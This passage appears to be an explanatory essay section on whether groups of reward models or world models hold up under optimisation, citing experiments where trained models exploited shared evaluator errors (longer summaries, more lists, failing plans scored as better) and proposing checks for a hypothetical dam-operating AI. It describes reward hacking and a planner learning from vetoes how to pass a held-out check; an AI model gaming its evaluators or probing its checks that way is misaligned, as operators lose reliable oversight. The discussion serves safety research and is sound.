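Letting the AI plan with its own model and showing the checking models only its final choice may not be safer. The checking models would evaluate one plan instead of thousands, but if the AI's model shares their errors, the plan it rates highest may already exploit those errors.

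### Experiments with search

Eisenstein and colleagues carried out the classic experiment on whether several models resist this kind of search. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the *random seed*, which sets a model's starting point and here also determined which part of a large collection of web text it was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

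The experiment applied optimization pressure by having a language model write up to 64 summaries of a text and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat an unselected one from the same language model.

| Used to choose the summary | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that differ in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% |
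| Five that differ in pretraining seed | 90% |

Differences in pretraining thus removed about a third of the failures, and differences in fine-tuning removed about a seventh. This supports making builders differ early in training, although the judge had learned from the same human preferences as the models it judged.

Stronger optimisation exposed errors that all five reward models shared. When the researchers trained language models to maximise the combined score, the share of a chatbot's answers containing a list rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to about half. Models trained to write good summaries made them twice as long, while models trained to write accurate ones made them short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the group gave higher scores for these changes. The researchers suggest that training produced answers very different from any the reward models had seen,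 and that the reward models all extrapolated to these answers in the same way.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an AI trained on mathematics problems with a group of AI evaluators became more accurate at first, then less accurate while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces this kind of exploitation and calculates how quickly the benefit grows. But averaging over many training runs only brings the result closer to that of a typical run, so any error that every run makes remains.

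The same happens with world models that are neural networks. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), a standard search method planned a route through a door between two rooms. Its plans worked 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the world model predicted increasingly good outcomes for the chosen plans. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, this share was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven and at most 8 per cent in the other six.

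Tian and colleagues traced the problem with the door task to a units error in the training data. The agent moved two units per action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the world model underestimated the effect of each action on position. Penalising plans on which five versions of the network disagreed raised success from 39 to 61 per cent, while correcting the data raised it to 82 per cent. The penalty only partly made up for the error in the data, which all five versions had learned from.

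Tian and colleagues got better results with a different kind of check. They trained a small network to infer the action between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. This raised the success rate to 76 per cent without correcting the data. For a dam, an equivalent check might infer from the predicted water levels how much water the gates must have released, and compare that with the plan.

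Disagreement among models may be least informative about their error in the situations that search is most likely to reach. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five networks predicted their error fairly well when the actions resembled those of a trained controller (rank correlation 0.68), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.03).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, or ways of choosing actions, in the opposite order from reality. It proves that if the set of possible policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Both policies in the pair might be safe, so the result doesn't show that a model would lead to unsafe operation of a dam. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which large reversals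 can't occur.

Short horizons seem to help in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual results on one simulated control task, probably because the system looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Replanning also helped in the door task, where stopping each search after 10 rounds and allowing a second plan raised success to 88 per cent. A dam operator could have the AI replan every hour from the measured water level. That would correct small errors, but it would be too late to help if an earlier plan had already let the reservoir get too full before a storm.

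An operator can also test the models by having a second AI search for the most extreme plans that pass all of them. Engineers could then inspect those plans for dangers that the models leave out. It would also be sensible to keep one model out of the planning AI's reach and use it only for the final check. The planning AI can learn something from each veto about how to pass that check, so the operator should limit how many plans it may resubmit.
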